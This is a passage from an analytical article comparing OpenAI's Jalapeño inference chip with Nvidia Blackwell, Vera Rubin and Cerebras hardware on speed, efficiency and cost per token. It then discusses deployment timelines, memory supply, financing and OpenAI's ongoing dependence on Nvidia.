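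Another fast system shows a similar loss. Cerebras makes processors the size of a whole silicon wafer, and OpenAI rents them to serve some of its models. According to OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol generates up to 750 tokens a second on them, up to 14 times its normal speed. But Er (2026), in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*, reports that whole jobs finished only 5.6 times faster on GDP-Val, a set of professional tasks such as financial models and engineering reports. If the wafers ran at their top speed throughout, these figures imply that generating tokens took about 88% of the original time and everything else took 12%.

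Those shares allow a second estimate of Jalapeño's speedup. A GDP-Val job that takes 100 seconds at the normal speed of about 54 tokens a second would take about 40 seconds at the GB300's 169 tokens a second and about 18 at Jalapeño's 700, making Jalapeño 2.2 times faster. If the GB300 used multi-token prediction, Jalapeño would be about 1.5 times faster. Both figures are a little higher than in the bug-fixing example because these tasks involve less waiting for tools.

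The value of a faster response depends on what the person does while waiting. Jeffrey Wang, a researcher at OpenAI, told Cerebras that tasks that used to take a couple of minutes now finish before there is time to switch to something else. Cutting a five-minute task to just under three minutes probably wouldn't have that effect, since either wait is long enough to start another job. But even a minute saved matters to an engineer trying to end an outage.

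### Long prompts and short answers

Real agent traffic has much longer prompts, mostly cached, and shorter answers than this example. At the DeepSeek speeds, the median AgentX answer of 444 tokens takes 0.6 seconds on Jalapeño and 2.6 seconds on the GB300, so the faster decode saves 2 seconds per call instead of more than 4.

The wait for the first token then makes up more of each call. This wait covers queuing, fetching the cache and prefill for about 1,100 new tokens. OpenAI has not published it for either system, so the table below uses the same assumed wait for both. Tool time is again 4 seconds.

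| Wait for the first token | GB300, per step | Jalapeño, per step | Speed-up | Speed-up if the GB300 uses multi-token prediction |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 s | 7.1 s | 5.1 s | 1.4× | 1.2× |
| 2 s | 8.6 s | 6.6 s | 1.3× | 1.1× |

On GPT-OSS, Jalapeño seems to have started its answers about 0.3 seconds later than the GB200. If so, the GB200 would finish first on answers shorter than about 270 tokens, and the delay would cut Jalapeño's speed advantage on a 444-token answer from 1.7 times to 1.3 times. These estimates are for new prompts of about 8,000 tokens. Prefix caching would shorten the delay if it comes from prefill, but not if it is a fixed software delay.

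A cache miss adds far more delay. Jalapeño took about 0.22 seconds to produce its first DeepSeek token from a prompt of roughly 7,400 tokens. At that rate, reprocessing the median AgentX prompt of about 142,000 tokens would take more than 4 seconds, twice the time that faster decoding saves on a typical call. An agent service on Jalapeño therefore needs very reliable caching and routing.

Occasional slow calls also delay agents more than the average wait indicates. SemiAnalysis warns that some requests can wait a long time for their first token even when the average wait is low, for example when a subagent is stuck behind a long prefill. If one subagent in ten is delayed this way, a main agent that needs results from four subagents has a 34% chance of waiting for at least one delayed subagent. Consistent response times can therefore help agents more than a faster best case.

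Some agent work hardly depends on latency. Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI's engineers are interested in how to coherently use a million attempts at the same problem. Parallel attempts need a lot of throughput, but it doesn't matter much if each one takes a few seconds longer.

### What speed costs now

OpenAI already sells the same model at several speeds. These are the options for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship it introduced before GPT-6.2:

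| Tier | Price per million output tokens | Speed |
|---|---:|---|
| Batch and Flex | $25 | for work that can wait |
| Standard | $50 | about 37 tokens/s |
| Fast | $100 | up to 2.5 times Standard, on GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Ultrafast | $300 | up to 300 tokens/s |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the prices of the first three tiers, and OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists the Ultrafast price. *OpenAI年度发布会实录* ("A Record of OpenAI's Annual Launch Event"; 赛博禅心, 2026), a Chinese report on OpenAI's September developer conference, gives the top speed. Ultrafast is up to eight times as fast as Standard, so Standard would run at about 37 tokens a second. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* guarantees at least 80 tokens a second 99% of the time.

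Each tier balances throughput and latency differently, from batch work on fully loaded systems to Ultrafast on lightly loaded ones. OpenAI charges 12 times as much for an Ultrafast token as for a batch token.

On DeepSeek R1, the GB300 produces 100 times fewer tokens per kilowatt at its top speed of 169 tokens a second than it does when fully loaded. A price 12 times the batch rate could not cover that difference. Ultrafast therefore probably makes a less extreme trade-off between speed and efficiency, with help from speculative decoding and better kernels. Harris says OpenAI used its own models to optimise the software. At the same 169 tokens a second, Jalapeño produces only 1.6 times fewer tokens than at its peak, so a fast tier on Jalapeño could cost OpenAI little more than batch work.

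OpenAI makes three promises about service tiers on Jalapeño. The simplest is higher efficiency for batch work, and the chip's 1.5 to 1.9-fold lead at peak throughput supports it. Another is fast service that is as efficient as today's batch work. This held for DeepSeek against the GB300 with ordinary decoding, but not for the other two models.

The most ambitious possibility is ultra-fast service at the efficiency of today's fast mode. On DeepSeek, Jalapeño's fastest setting gives one user 700 tokens a second. At that speed, it handles about 970 mixed tokens per second per kilowatt with eight chips, or 240 with 32, compared with 118 for the GB300 at its own top speed. If "fast mode" means 169 tokens a second, Jalapeño is about four times as fast and uses less energy per token.

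A fast mode of 80 to 100 tokens a second would be harder to match, because GPUs are much more efficient at those speeds. On Kimi K2.5 at 100 tokens a second, Jalapeño's ninefold lead implies that the next-best chip handles between 600 and 2,000 mixed tokens per second per kilowatt. At its top speed of 694 tokens a second, Jalapeño handles about 1,000 per kilowatt with eight chips and 260 with 32. The promise is plausible for Kimi with eight chips but false with 32. OpenAI has not said which speeds the promise refers to.

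Standard users get about 37 tokens a second today, far less than Blackwell can deliver, because OpenAI runs that tier at a slower speed that lowers the cost per token. A more efficient chip lets OpenAI raise the speed at the same cost, or keep the speed and serve more people. A company short of power has good reason to serve more people, and OpenAI lists "more reliable access as demand grows" among the benefits. Free ChatGPT users might notice fewer limits before faster answers.

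Ultrafast seems scarce. Among ChatGPT's individual plans, OpenAI included it in a new $500-a-month plan with 25 times the usage of Plus. The same day, OpenAI announced that it would halve the usage allowance of its $200 plan from 30 October (Constantin, 2026, *‘A new renaissance of creativity’*). However, it has cut the Ultrafast price for GPT-6.2 to three times the Standard rate until the end of February 2027, after which the price returns to six times.

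Software improvements can also shorten an agent's run. According to 赛博禅心, OpenAI said at the September conference that its API now returned the first token more than 45% faster and handled tool calls more than 30% faster. Such gains make a fast chip more valuable. If the 4-second pause in the bug-fixing example fell to 2.8 seconds, Jalapeño's lead would rise from 1.8 times to 2 times.

### OpenAI's own models on the chip

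The only OpenAI product model with a published speed on Jalapeño is GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex designed for real-time coding. Shan and colleagues report that engineers demonstrated Codex running this model at 1.2 milliseconds per token, or about 830 tokens a second.

That is very fast, but customers could already use the model at a higher speed. In February, OpenAI promised more than 1,000 tokens a second on Cerebras hardware (*Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark*, 2026). The Jalapeño demonstration ran on early silicon and software, and it isn't clear whether both systems used speculative decoding. If only one did, that could easily account for a difference of this size.

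OpenAI says Jalapeño's lead grows with larger models but has given no figures. GPT-6 Astra runs at up to 300 tokens a second on Blackwell GPUs. If Jalapeño ran it 2.2 times as fast, matching its latency lead on DeepSeek over a GB300 with multi-token prediction, Astra would reach roughly 660 tokens a second. The real figure could be quite different, because Astra's size is secret and 300 is the speed OpenAI chose to sell, not necessarily the fastest Blackwell can run it.

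### The other route: memory on the processor

Cerebras gets its speed by keeping a model's weights in SRAM, or fast on-chip memory, instead of fetching them from external memory. Each wafer has 44 gigabytes of SRAM, and the model's layers are split across several wafers. Each token passes through the wafers in order. Different wafers can process different users' tokens at the same time, so the hardware needn't sit idle.

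Current speeds for a single user look like this:

| Hardware | Model | Tokens per second | Availability |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Jalapeño | GPT-OSS 120B | 1,459 | laboratory |
| Jalapeño | GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | about 830 | laboratory |
| Jalapeño | DeepSeek R1 | 700 | laboratory |
| Cerebras | GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | over 1,000 | research preview, February 2026 |
| Cerebras | GPT-5.6 Sol | up to 750 | limited preview, August 2026 |
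| Nvidia Blackwell | GPT-6 Astra | up to 300 | on sale since autumn 2026 |

Only Codex-Spark appears on two kinds of hardware, so the other rows don't show which hardware is faster. Still, Jalapeño's speed is clearly in the same range as Cerebras's, although Jalapeño uses ordinary stacked memory. This may be partly because reading weights takes only about a tenth of Jalapeño's time per token on DeepSeek, if the model runs on eight chips. Cerebras's SRAM can shorten that step, but both designs still have to run the layers in order and move results between them.

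SRAM's main drawback is its small capacity. DeepSeek R1's 336 gigabytes of weights would need eight Cerebras wafers, leaving 16 gigabytes free. The cache for a median AgentX prompt takes 8.7 gigabytes, so only one such session would fit. Eight Jalapeño chips would have room for about 175 sessions after loading the same weights. Cerebras can add wafers, and Er argues that the approach scales smoothly to larger models, but each wafer adds cost, and long agent sessions need the most memory.

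The preview announcement for GPT-5.6 Sol gave no price, and neither company has published tokens per kilowatt for the service, so outsiders can't compare the cost of Jalapeño's speed with the cost of Cerebras's. OpenAI limited the preview to selected customers and said it would expand access "as capacity grows". Seven weeks later, it brought Ultrafast to GPT-6 Astra using Nvidia's GPUs.

Another option is to combine the two kinds of memory. Gimlet, a cloud company, pairs Cerebras wafers with GPUs and sends each phase of a request to the hardware that suits it. Lagonsin (2026), in *Gimlet & Cerebras to deliver AI inference at speed*, reports that the system is already running for private customers and that Gimlet plans 100 megawatts of Cerebras capacity and aims for up to 3,000 tokens a second. OpenAI's forecast for Jalapeño with multi-token prediction works out to 2,100 to 3,500 tokens a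 second on DeepSeek. At 3,000 tokens a second, a 444-token reply would take 0.15 seconds, about half a second less than at Jalapeño's current speed, but the tools in the bug-fixing example would still take 4 seconds per call.

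## Does the lead hold against Nvidia's newer hardware and software?

When OpenAI published its comparison with Blackwell, Nvidia was already starting to ship Blackwell's successor, Vera Rubin. Like Jalapeño, Rubin GPUs use HBM4 memory and TSMC's 3-nanometre process, while Blackwell uses older memory and an older process. Shan and colleagues call the comparison with Blackwell "somewhat incomplete and unfair", and would expect a new custom chip to win it.

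### Jalapeño and Rubin on paper

A Rubin GPU has two compute dies, each about as big as Jalapeño's. The table's chip figures come from Shan and colleagues, and its memory bandwidth and rack power figures come from *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*, a guide by the server maker 2CRSi. The ranges cover Rubin's lower and higher power settings.

| | Jalapeño | Rubin (one GPU package) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Memory | 232 GB | 288 GB |
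| Memory bandwidth | 15.4 TB/s | 22 TB/s |
| 4-bit arithmetic | 13.4 petaflops | 35 petaflops |
| Rated power per compute die | 700 W | 900–1,150 W |
| Rated power per package | 700 W | 1,800–2,300 W |
| Bandwidth per kilowatt of chip power | 22 TB/s | 10–12 TB/s |
| 4-bit arithmetic per kilowatt of chip power | 19 petaflops | 15–19 petaflops |
| Rack power per chip | 1.26 kW | 2.6–3.2 kW |
| Bandwidth per kilowatt of rack power | 12 TB/s | 7–8 TB/s |
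| 4-bit arithmetic per kilowatt of rack power | 10.7 petaflops | 11–13 petaflops |

Jalapeño has almost four times the GB300's memory bandwidth per watt, but only about twice Rubin's. At its lower power setting, Rubin matches Jalapeño's arithmetic per watt. Rubin is slightly ahead on arithmetic per watt across the whole rack, because Jalapeño's host processors and switches use so much power. On paper, Rubin should do better at prefill and with very large batches, and Jalapeño should do better at decode with fewer users.

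When a system serves one user, delays that these specifications don't cover take up most of Jalapeño's time and an even larger share of a GPU's. In *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) think Rubin's delay in getting data from memory is unlikely to be shorter than Blackwell's. Rubin does reduce some other delays. Its GPUs exchange fewer back-and-forth messages when they share results, and a kernel can start on finished parts of the previous kernel's work without waiting for the rest.

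### Vera Rubin's first results

CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia hardware, published the first measurements of Vera Rubin in July 2026. It ran DeepSeek R1 with the 8k/1k request size that OpenAI later used, with multi-token prediction and disaggregation switched on. At about 150 tokens a second per user, Vera Rubin produced ten times as many output tokens per megawatt as the GB200.

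Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Enters The Stage With A Monstrous 10x Uplift*, reports the two results as 800,000 and 80,000 tokens a second at "150MW", but the 150 is almost certainly the speed per user, and the throughput figures are per megawatt.

CoreWeave used GB200 results from 2025 as its baseline. Ibarra and colleagues repeated the comparison with Nvidia's results from July 2026, after months of software improvements, and found a smaller lead over the GB300:

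| Speed per user | Vera Rubin's output per megawatt, relative to the GB300's |
|---|---:|
| Up to 100 tokens/s | about 2× |
| About 200 tokens/s | about 4× |
| 300 tokens/s | 5.4× |
| 350 tokens/s | the GB300 has no result |

SemiAnalysis often gives the 5.4 ratio as Vera Rubin's lead over the GB200, including in its August article on Jalapeño. But in the detailed July results, that ratio is the lead over the GB300 at 300 tokens a second per user. The GB200 can't reach that speed, and the GB300 barely reaches it, which is why the ratio is so high.

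### Jalapeño against Vera Rubin

In August, Shan and colleagues compared Jalapeño's results with CoreWeave's and concluded that "even when compared with Rubin, Jalapeño wins" on output per megawatt, although Rubin used multi-token prediction and Jalapeño did not.

The published DeepSeek figures allow a rough check. The table converts Jalapeño's results to output tokens per megawatt of utility power, using the earlier estimate of 1.42 kilowatts per chip. Vera Rubin's full-load figure is also an estimate, set at twice the GB300's peak with multi-token prediction.

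| DeepSeek R1, output tokens/s per megawatt | Vera Rubin, multi-token | Jalapeño, single-token |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full load | about 1.9 million | about 1.1 million |
| 150 tokens/s per user (Jalapeño: 169) | 800,000 | about 670,000 |
| 350 tokens/s per user | 70,700 | roughly 180,000–280,000 |
| 700 tokens/s per user | no result | 13,000–53,000 |

The range at 700 tokens a second depends on whether OpenAI used 32 chips or eight. The range at 350 assumes that Jalapeño's throughput falls at a steady rate between its results at 169 and 700.

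On these figures, Jalapeño and Vera Rubin are close at around 150 tokens a second per user. Jalapeño is two and a half to four times ahead at 350, but Vera Rubin does more work per megawatt at full load. This is less favourable to Jalapeño than the result Shan and colleagues reported. Their power estimates may differ from those used here, but a small difference in power wouldn't eliminate Vera Rubin's lead at full load, and neither would the 25% gain they expect from the B0 revision.

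### Cost per token

Shan and colleagues found that Jalapeño and Vera Rubin produce almost the same number of output tokens per dollar, counting the cost of buying, housing and running the hardware. Ibarra and colleagues put that cost at $3.57 an hour per Rubin GPU, compared with $2.36 for a GB300 and $1.84 for a GB200. Rubin's tokens are still cheaper than Blackwell's at every speed because its output rises by more than its cost. They cost about a third less than the GB200's at up to 100 tokens a second per user, and about two thirds less at 200.

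At 350 tokens a second per user, a million output tokens from Vera Rubin cost $4.18. That cost and the throughput at that speed imply about 3.4 kilowatts of utility power per GPU, so a megawatt of Rubin hardware costs roughly $1,060 an hour. Electricity at $60 per megawatt-hour is about 6% of that. Reducing a chip's power use therefore does little to lower the cost of a token directly, and its purchase price matters much more.

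If Jalapeño produces more tokens per megawatt but the same number per dollar, a megawatt of Jalapeño must cost more than a megawatt of Rubin. That is plausible because a megawatt powers about 700 Jalapeño chips but only about 300 Rubin GPUs. OpenAI can accept the higher cost if electricity limits it more than money does.

Shan and colleagues attribute part of Jalapeño's low cost to Broadcom's profit margins, which are high but lower than Nvidia's. They forecast that multi-token prediction will make Jalapeño's tokens three to five times cheaper. That seems too optimistic for a busy system, since the technique raised the GB300's peak throughput on DeepSeek only about 1.1 times.

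### Is early software a fair match for early software?

Shan and colleagues compare chips at similar stages of development. They set Jalapeño's August results beside Vera Rubin's from July and the GB200's from 2025, because each system was new at the time. Ibarra and colleagues had preferred results from the same date, arguing that these are more relevant to someone buying capacity today.

The choice matters a lot for Blackwell. At 150 tokens a second per user, Vera Rubin is ten times ahead of the 2025 GB200 but only two to four times ahead of the July 2026 GB300. The choice matters less for Jalapeño and Vera Rubin, because both are new and their results are only five weeks apart.

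Even so, the software for Rubin and Jalapeño wasn't equally mature. Rubin can run kernels written for Blackwell, so Nvidia's engineers started with working software, while OpenAI's started with none. But CoreWeave used a pre-production rack and had finished setting up its first Vera Rubin system only in early June, while OpenAI had worked on its silicon for about three months.

Five weeks can also make a large difference at this stage. OpenAI more than doubled Jalapeño's throughput at some speeds in less than two weeks, so a lead of 10 or 20% over Rubin could be due entirely to the later date.

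Both chips have room to improve. No published Jalapeño result uses multi-token prediction yet. Rubin supports a new format that stores each weight as a 3-bit number pointing to one of eight values in a table. Each block of 512 weights shares a table, so the format averages 3.125 bits per weight, compared with 4.25 for MXFP4. The open model Kimi K3 would shrink from about 1,490 gigabytes to 1,090, and the GPU would read about a quarter less data for each token. The effect on accuracy will depend on how well engineers choose the table values.

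Rubin can also skip half of the attention scores and do the next multiplication at twice the speed. Ibarra and colleagues suspect that discarding half the scores could make answers worse. CoreWeave doesn't seem to have used this feature.

### What "up to 30 times" means

On 24 August, the day before OpenAI published its results, Nvidia previewed Vera Rubin's performance on AgentX, the benchmark that replays coding-agent sessions. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* reports that Vera Rubin delivers up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt and up to 35 times lower cost per token.

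The 30-fold result is for DeepSeek V4 Pro at 160 tokens a second per user, according to Nvidia's technical account. "Up to" means the ratio is highest at this speed. Rubin has about twice the GB300's memory bandwidth per watt and at most 1.8 times its arithmetic, so the specifications alone would account for about a twofold lead. The rest probably comes mostly from the GB300 running near its speed limit, where it can serve very few users. OpenAI's 104-fold figure arises the same way.

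It is tempting to combine the two companies' ratios, but the answer depends entirely on which ones are used:

- Rubin does 30 times the GB300's work and Jalapeño does 1.7 times, so Rubin is 18 times ahead of Jalapeño.
- Jalapeño does 104 times the GB300's work and Rubin does 30 times, so Jalapeño is 3.5 times ahead of Rubin.

Neither calculation is valid because the figures measure the GB300's work under different conditions. Nvidia's figure is for a newer model and very long prompts that the system has mostly processed before. OpenAI's figures are for DeepSeek R1 and new prompts of about 8,000 tokens. The 1.7 and the 104 also come from opposite ends of the GB300's curve.

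### How well tuned was the GB300?

OpenAI's 54- to 104-fold leads are over GB300 and GB200 systems serving one user, and better software could make those systems faster.

TileRT, an open-source project, compiles a model's whole decode phase into one long-running kernel, much like OpenAI's gigakernel. In a test published on 10 August, Shan and colleagues used it to run the 744-billion-parameter model GLM-5 on eight B200 GPUs. One user got 340 tokens a second on 8k/1k requests. The best result with ordinary software was 181, from a GB300 rack that used 4-bit numbers and multi-token prediction. TileRT was 1.9 times as fast, despite using older GPUs and 8-bit numbers. The best ordinary result with 8-bit numbers was 114, a third of TileRT's speed.

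When a system serves one user at a time, its throughput rises in step with that user's speed. If TileRT's gain carried over to the models in OpenAI's test, the largest leads would shrink by the same factor:

| Jalapeño's throughput lead at the Nvidia system's original top speed | As published | If Nvidia's system ran 1.9× faster | If it ran 3× faster |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 54× | 28× | 18× |
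| DeepSeek R1 | 104× | 55× | 35× |
| Kimi K2.5 | 56× | 30× | 19× |

Jalapeño's lead in time between tokens on DeepSeek would fall from 4.1 times to 2.2 or 1.4.

The gain may not carry over fully. vLLM (2026) charts TileRT's speed on a closely related model with and without multi-token prediction, which produces an average of 3.2 tokens per pass. If the 340 figure includes multi-token prediction, it isn't directly comparable with Jalapeño's single-token speeds, and a GPU generating one token per pass would be much slower.

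TileRT handles only one request at a time on each group of GPUs, and engineers have to do a lot of work for every new model design. In August it supported only a few models. Even so, Xiaomi and the Chinese AI company Z.ai use it for fast versions of their services, so this kind of tuning is practical for at least some operators.

Multi-token prediction alone makes a larger difference to the 104-fold lead. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* lists the GB200 at 826 tokens a second per GPU when each user gets 175 tokens a second. That is about 690 tokens a second per kilowatt of rated power. OpenAI used a figure of 118 for the newer GB300, at 169 tokens a second per user. The SemiAnalysis figures almost certainly include multi-token prediction, because the GB200 there reaches at least 250 tokens a second per user. If they are for 8k/1k requests, Jalapeño's lead at this speed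 is about 18 times rather than 104.

An 18-fold lead is still very large, and Jalapeño should also improve when it uses multi-token prediction. But an operator's gain over a well-configured Nvidia system at that speed would probably be closer to 18-fold than to 104-fold.

### Newer models

In August, Jalapeño had no results for DeepSeek V4 Pro or Kimi K3, which Nvidia and AMD had already run on AgentX. Memory shouldn't be an obstacle, since Kimi K3's weights would fit on one eight-chip tray with about 370 gigabytes to spare. It is harder to predict whether the software would be an obstacle.

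The Nvidia and AMD results show how much software matters when a model is new. Kimi K3 is too big for a single server with eight B200 GPUs, and the usual way to spread it across servers didn't work with speculative decoding until shortly before the August report. According to Quilici and colleagues, the B200 therefore fell well behind AMD's MI355X. The MI355X ran short prompts from the first day, but its standard software was unusable for long agent sessions in the first week.

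With AMD's own software, the MI355X later did more work per dollar than a GB300 rack on Kimi K3, at least for requests that took 40 to 60 seconds. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, the MI355X matched the B200 on cost with one software package until 21 August, when an update to another package put the B200 ahead. On Qwen3.5, Nvidia was more than 20 times ahead at 90 tokens a second per user. A chip's lead on DeepSeek R1 is therefore weak evidence of how it will first perform on a new model.

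Newer results for Vera Rubin appeared in November in MLPerf Endpoints, an industry benchmark that also uses agent workloads. Nvidia (2026) gives these figures for Kimi K3:

| | Vera Rubin | GB300 |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPUs | 32 | 48 |
| Requests at once | 1,024 | 48 |
| Tokens/s per user, including the wait for the first token | 50.4 | 56.2 |
| Tokens/s, whole system | 41,414 | 2,210 |
| Power | 100.9 kW | 60 kW |
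| Tokens/s per kilowatt | 410 | 37 |
| 90% of first tokens arrive within | 4.7 s | 2.3 s |

Vera Rubin did 11 times as much work per kilowatt as the GB300. The two power figures may not cover the same equipment, because the GB300's works out to 1.25 kilowatts per GPU, less than the rating of the GPU package alone. Using the GB300's rack power instead would raise the ratio to about 17.

At similar speeds per user on DeepSeek R1, Vera Rubin was only about twice as efficient as the GB300. Its advantage seems to grow much larger with large models and long prompts, and the GB300 is clearly near its limit when it can serve only one request per GPU at this speed. If so, the GB300's results are a poor guide to Rubin's performance on the workloads OpenAI cares about most.

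Ian Buck, an Nvidia vice-president, argued in a talk that making each generation 10 to 30 times faster is a better way to lower the cost of AI than selling cheaper GPUs or using low-cost networks. Andy730 reported the talk in *英伟达副总裁Ian Buck：从 Vera Rubin 平台看 Agentic AI 时代的算力演进* ("Nvidia Vice-President Ian Buck: The Evolution of Computing in the Age of Agentic AI, Seen from the Vera Rubin Platform"). Nvidia says its links have a third of the delay of off-the-shelf Ethernet, which Jalapeño uses.

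Buck's argument is convincing where Rubin really is 10 times faster, because a Rubin GPU costs only about 1.5 times as much per hour as a GB300. It is weaker for DeepSeek R1 at ordinary speeds, where Rubin's tokens cost only about a third less than the GB200's. Ethernet evidently didn't prevent OpenAI from building a very fast system, since Jalapeño's fastest DeepSeek result is twice the highest speed per user in CoreWeave's Vera Rubin tests.

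## When will the chip serve users, and does OpenAI still need Nvidia?

OpenAI promised in June to deploy the first Jalapeño systems by the end of 2026. By early December it had not announced that the chip was serving users. It told Axios in August to expect a limited number of systems this year and more in 2027, so nearly all users will get their answers from other companies' chips for some time.

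Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts on 2 September that Broadcom had started shipping Jalapeño (Millward, 2026, *Broadcom Q3 Results*). A week earlier, Shan and colleagues had written that OpenAI had only engineering samples and would not have anything else for some time. Both can be right because the B0 revision was still in the factory in late August. Anything Broadcom had shipped by then was A0, the version in OpenAI's laboratory.

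Shan and colleagues expect production to rise gradually through 2027, with most output late in the year. Until January, OpenAI is gathering reliability data with its data-centre partners, including "neoclouds", which mainly rent out AI chips. A few test racks answering real requests at a partner's site would fulfil the June promise, though few people would notice. The next goal is 100 megawatts.

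The first news of a larger site came on 1 December, when The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips in SB Energy* reported that OpenAI may install about 300 megawatts of the chips in a data centre that it would lease from the developer SB Energy. SoftBank owns most of SB Energy and is a major investor in OpenAI. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its Custom Jalapeno Chips*, places the site near Austin, Texas, where SB Energy plans one building of about 300 megawatts and another of 450. Reuters' *OpenAI eyes SB Energy data center for 'Jalapeno' AI chips* (2026) also describes the deal as under discussion. None of the three gives a date for the first chips.

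### What has to go right

Broadcom expects OpenAI to deploy about 1.3 gigawatts of Jalapeño in 2027, according to SiliconANGLE's *Broadcom beats expectations as AI labs double down on custom chips* (2026). At the earlier estimate of 1.42 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the three targets would require roughly this much hardware:

| | 100 MW | 300 MW | 1.3 GW |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Jalapeño chips | 70,000 | 211,000 | 915,000 |
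| HBM4 memory modules | 420,000 | 1.3 million | 5.5 million |
| Pairs of racks | 550 | 1,650 | 7,150 |

Before the chip can serve users, OpenAI's engineers must repeat their A0 tests on B0. A serious fault would require another revision and delay the chip by months. TSMC also has to produce enough usable chips. The design tolerates some faulty cores and memory channels, but the die and its six memory modules share one package, and a packaging mistake can waste good memory along with the die.

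Memory may be the hardest part to get. Tan said Broadcom doesn't supply memory to its customers and that the shortage can delay their deployments. Shan and colleagues think Samsung probably makes Jalapeño's high-bandwidth memory (HBM4). Each Jalapeño chip uses little power, so a megawatt of them needs about 163 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory, compared with about 85 for a megawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips. For the same amount of electricity, a shortage would limit Jalapeño sooner than Rubin.

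Celestica and its partners would have to assemble and install an average of 20 pairs of racks a day throughout 2027 to reach 1.3 gigawatts. If half arrived in the last quarter, the rate that quarter would be nearly 40 a day. Each pair has 40 trays and thousands of copper connections. OpenAI is already trying to shorten the time between a rack's delivery and its first use.

The data centres also have to be ready. "We can ship significantly more," Tan told analysts, but he wondered whether customers could deploy the chips on time. Broadcom kept its forecast low partly because construction often runs late. If most Jalapeño chips ship at the end of 2027, much of the 1.3 gigawatts may not serve users until 2028.

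Reliability gets harder with scale. Suppose that a chip fails once every 50,000 hours on average, or nearly six years. (OpenAI has published no failure rate, so this number is invented.) The time between failures for a group is:

hours between failures = 50,000 ÷ number of chips

An eight-chip tray would then have a failure about every nine months, a full system of 2,048 chips one a day, and a 100-megawatt site one every 43 minutes. With tensor parallelism, one failed chip stops its whole group until the software moves the work elsewhere, so OpenAI has put spare capacity in its trays. Its tests until January should reveal parts that fail early, but they are too short to show how the chips age.

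Shan and colleagues consider the software "already proven" and expect most of the remaining problems to be in hardware. That seems a little optimistic, since the public runs used at most 32 chips and didn't test caching, routing or recovery from failures. Still, OpenAI does all of this on Nvidia's chips every day, and much of that software should carry over.

### Ten gigawatts by 2029

Jalapeño is the first product of an agreement that OpenAI and Broadcom announced in October 2025. The agreement covers 10 gigawatts of computing capacity between 2026 and 2029, according to Morningstar's *Broadcom*. Later generations of chips also count towards that total.

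The 1.3 gigawatts for 2027 is firmer than an ordinary sales forecast. Broadcom described it in June as a contractual commitment, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. Tan used weaker language in September about the years after 2027, saying Broadcom had "line of sight" to more than 5 gigawatts.

Broadcom's plans for Anthropic, its other big AI customer, help show when OpenAI might get those 5 gigawatts. Broadcom expects Anthropic to deploy about 5 gigawatts of Google's TPUs in 2027 and another 10 later. Adding OpenAI's 1.3 and 5 gigawatts brings the total to a little over 21. Broadcom's finance chief, Amie Thuener, separately said the company was working with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to enable more than 20 gigawatts for the same two customers by the end of 2028. If both statements describe the same plan, OpenAI would have over 6 gigawatts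 by then and would need to add up to 3.7 more in 2029.

Paying for the deployment is a separate problem. Tan expects Broadcom to ship $350 billion of AI semiconductors over two years for about 30 gigawatts of capacity, or nearly $12 billion per gigawatt. Morningstar's figures work out to about $10 billion per gigawatt. At those rates, Broadcom's part of the 2027 deployment would cost $13 billion to $15 billion. The whole deployment, including buildings, memory and power equipment, would cost $52 billion to $65 billion at the prices Spencer and Singh give for a cutting-edge data centre.

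Thuener said Broadcom was helping OpenAI and Anthropic cover the gap between their current cash flow and these investments. The first $35 billion from the arrangement went to a one-gigawatt project for Anthropic. Broadcom is also considering "residual value guarantees", according to SiliconANGLE. Broadcom would promise lenders that the chips will be worth a certain amount at a later date, and pay the difference if they are worth less. Lenders may want this promise for Jalapeño in particular, because a bank that seized the chips would have trouble finding another company that could program them.

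Microsoft's role is less clear. When OpenAI unveiled the chip in June, Tan named Microsoft as a partner in the data centres that would use it, and a press report has put Microsoft's share at 40% of the chips. OpenAI's announcement gives no share, and neither company seems to have confirmed the figure. Forty percent of the 1.3 gigawatts would be about 520 megawatts. The effect on OpenAI would depend on how Microsoft used its chips. If Microsoft ran OpenAI's models on them and rented the capacity to OpenAI, OpenAI would lose little more than some control, and Microsoft would take on a large part of the cost.

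### Why OpenAI still needs Nvidia

OpenAI can't train its models on Jalapeño. Training involves running the model forwards on some text, keeping the intermediate results, then working backwards through the layers to adjust every weight. This takes a lot of arithmetic, mostly on 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, and Jalapeño does 8-bit arithmetic at only a quarter of its 4-bit speed. OpenAI relied almost entirely on Nvidia for training and inference until it began using Cerebras's chips for some inference. In June, it told Axios that Nvidia remained a key partner, especially for training.

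Inference alone also needs far more capacity than Jalapeño can provide in 2027. The announcements that OpenAI made with its suppliers give a sense of the proportions:

| Supplier | Announced | Size | Timetable |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Nvidia | September 2025 | at least 10 GW | first gigawatt in the second half of 2026 |
| AMD | October 2025 | 6 GW | first gigawatt in the second half of 2026 |
| Broadcom, for OpenAI's own chips | October 2025 | 10 GW | 2026 to 2029 |
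| Cerebras | January 2026 | 0.75 GW | in stages through 2028 |

OpenAI's own chips make up 10 of these 27 gigawatts. These figures are from the original announcements, and the companies may have changed them since. The Nvidia agreement was a letter of intent, which doesn't oblige OpenAI to buy the announced amount.

A newer deal ties OpenAI more closely to Nvidia. In August, a week before the Jalapeño results, OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt data center campus in southern Ohio from SoftBank's SB Energy (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). The lease runs for 20 years, and Nvidia will back the financing for the first 5 gigawatts, become the exclusive chip supplier and invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Signs 20-Year 10-Gigawatt Ohio Data Center Lease Backed By Nvidia*).

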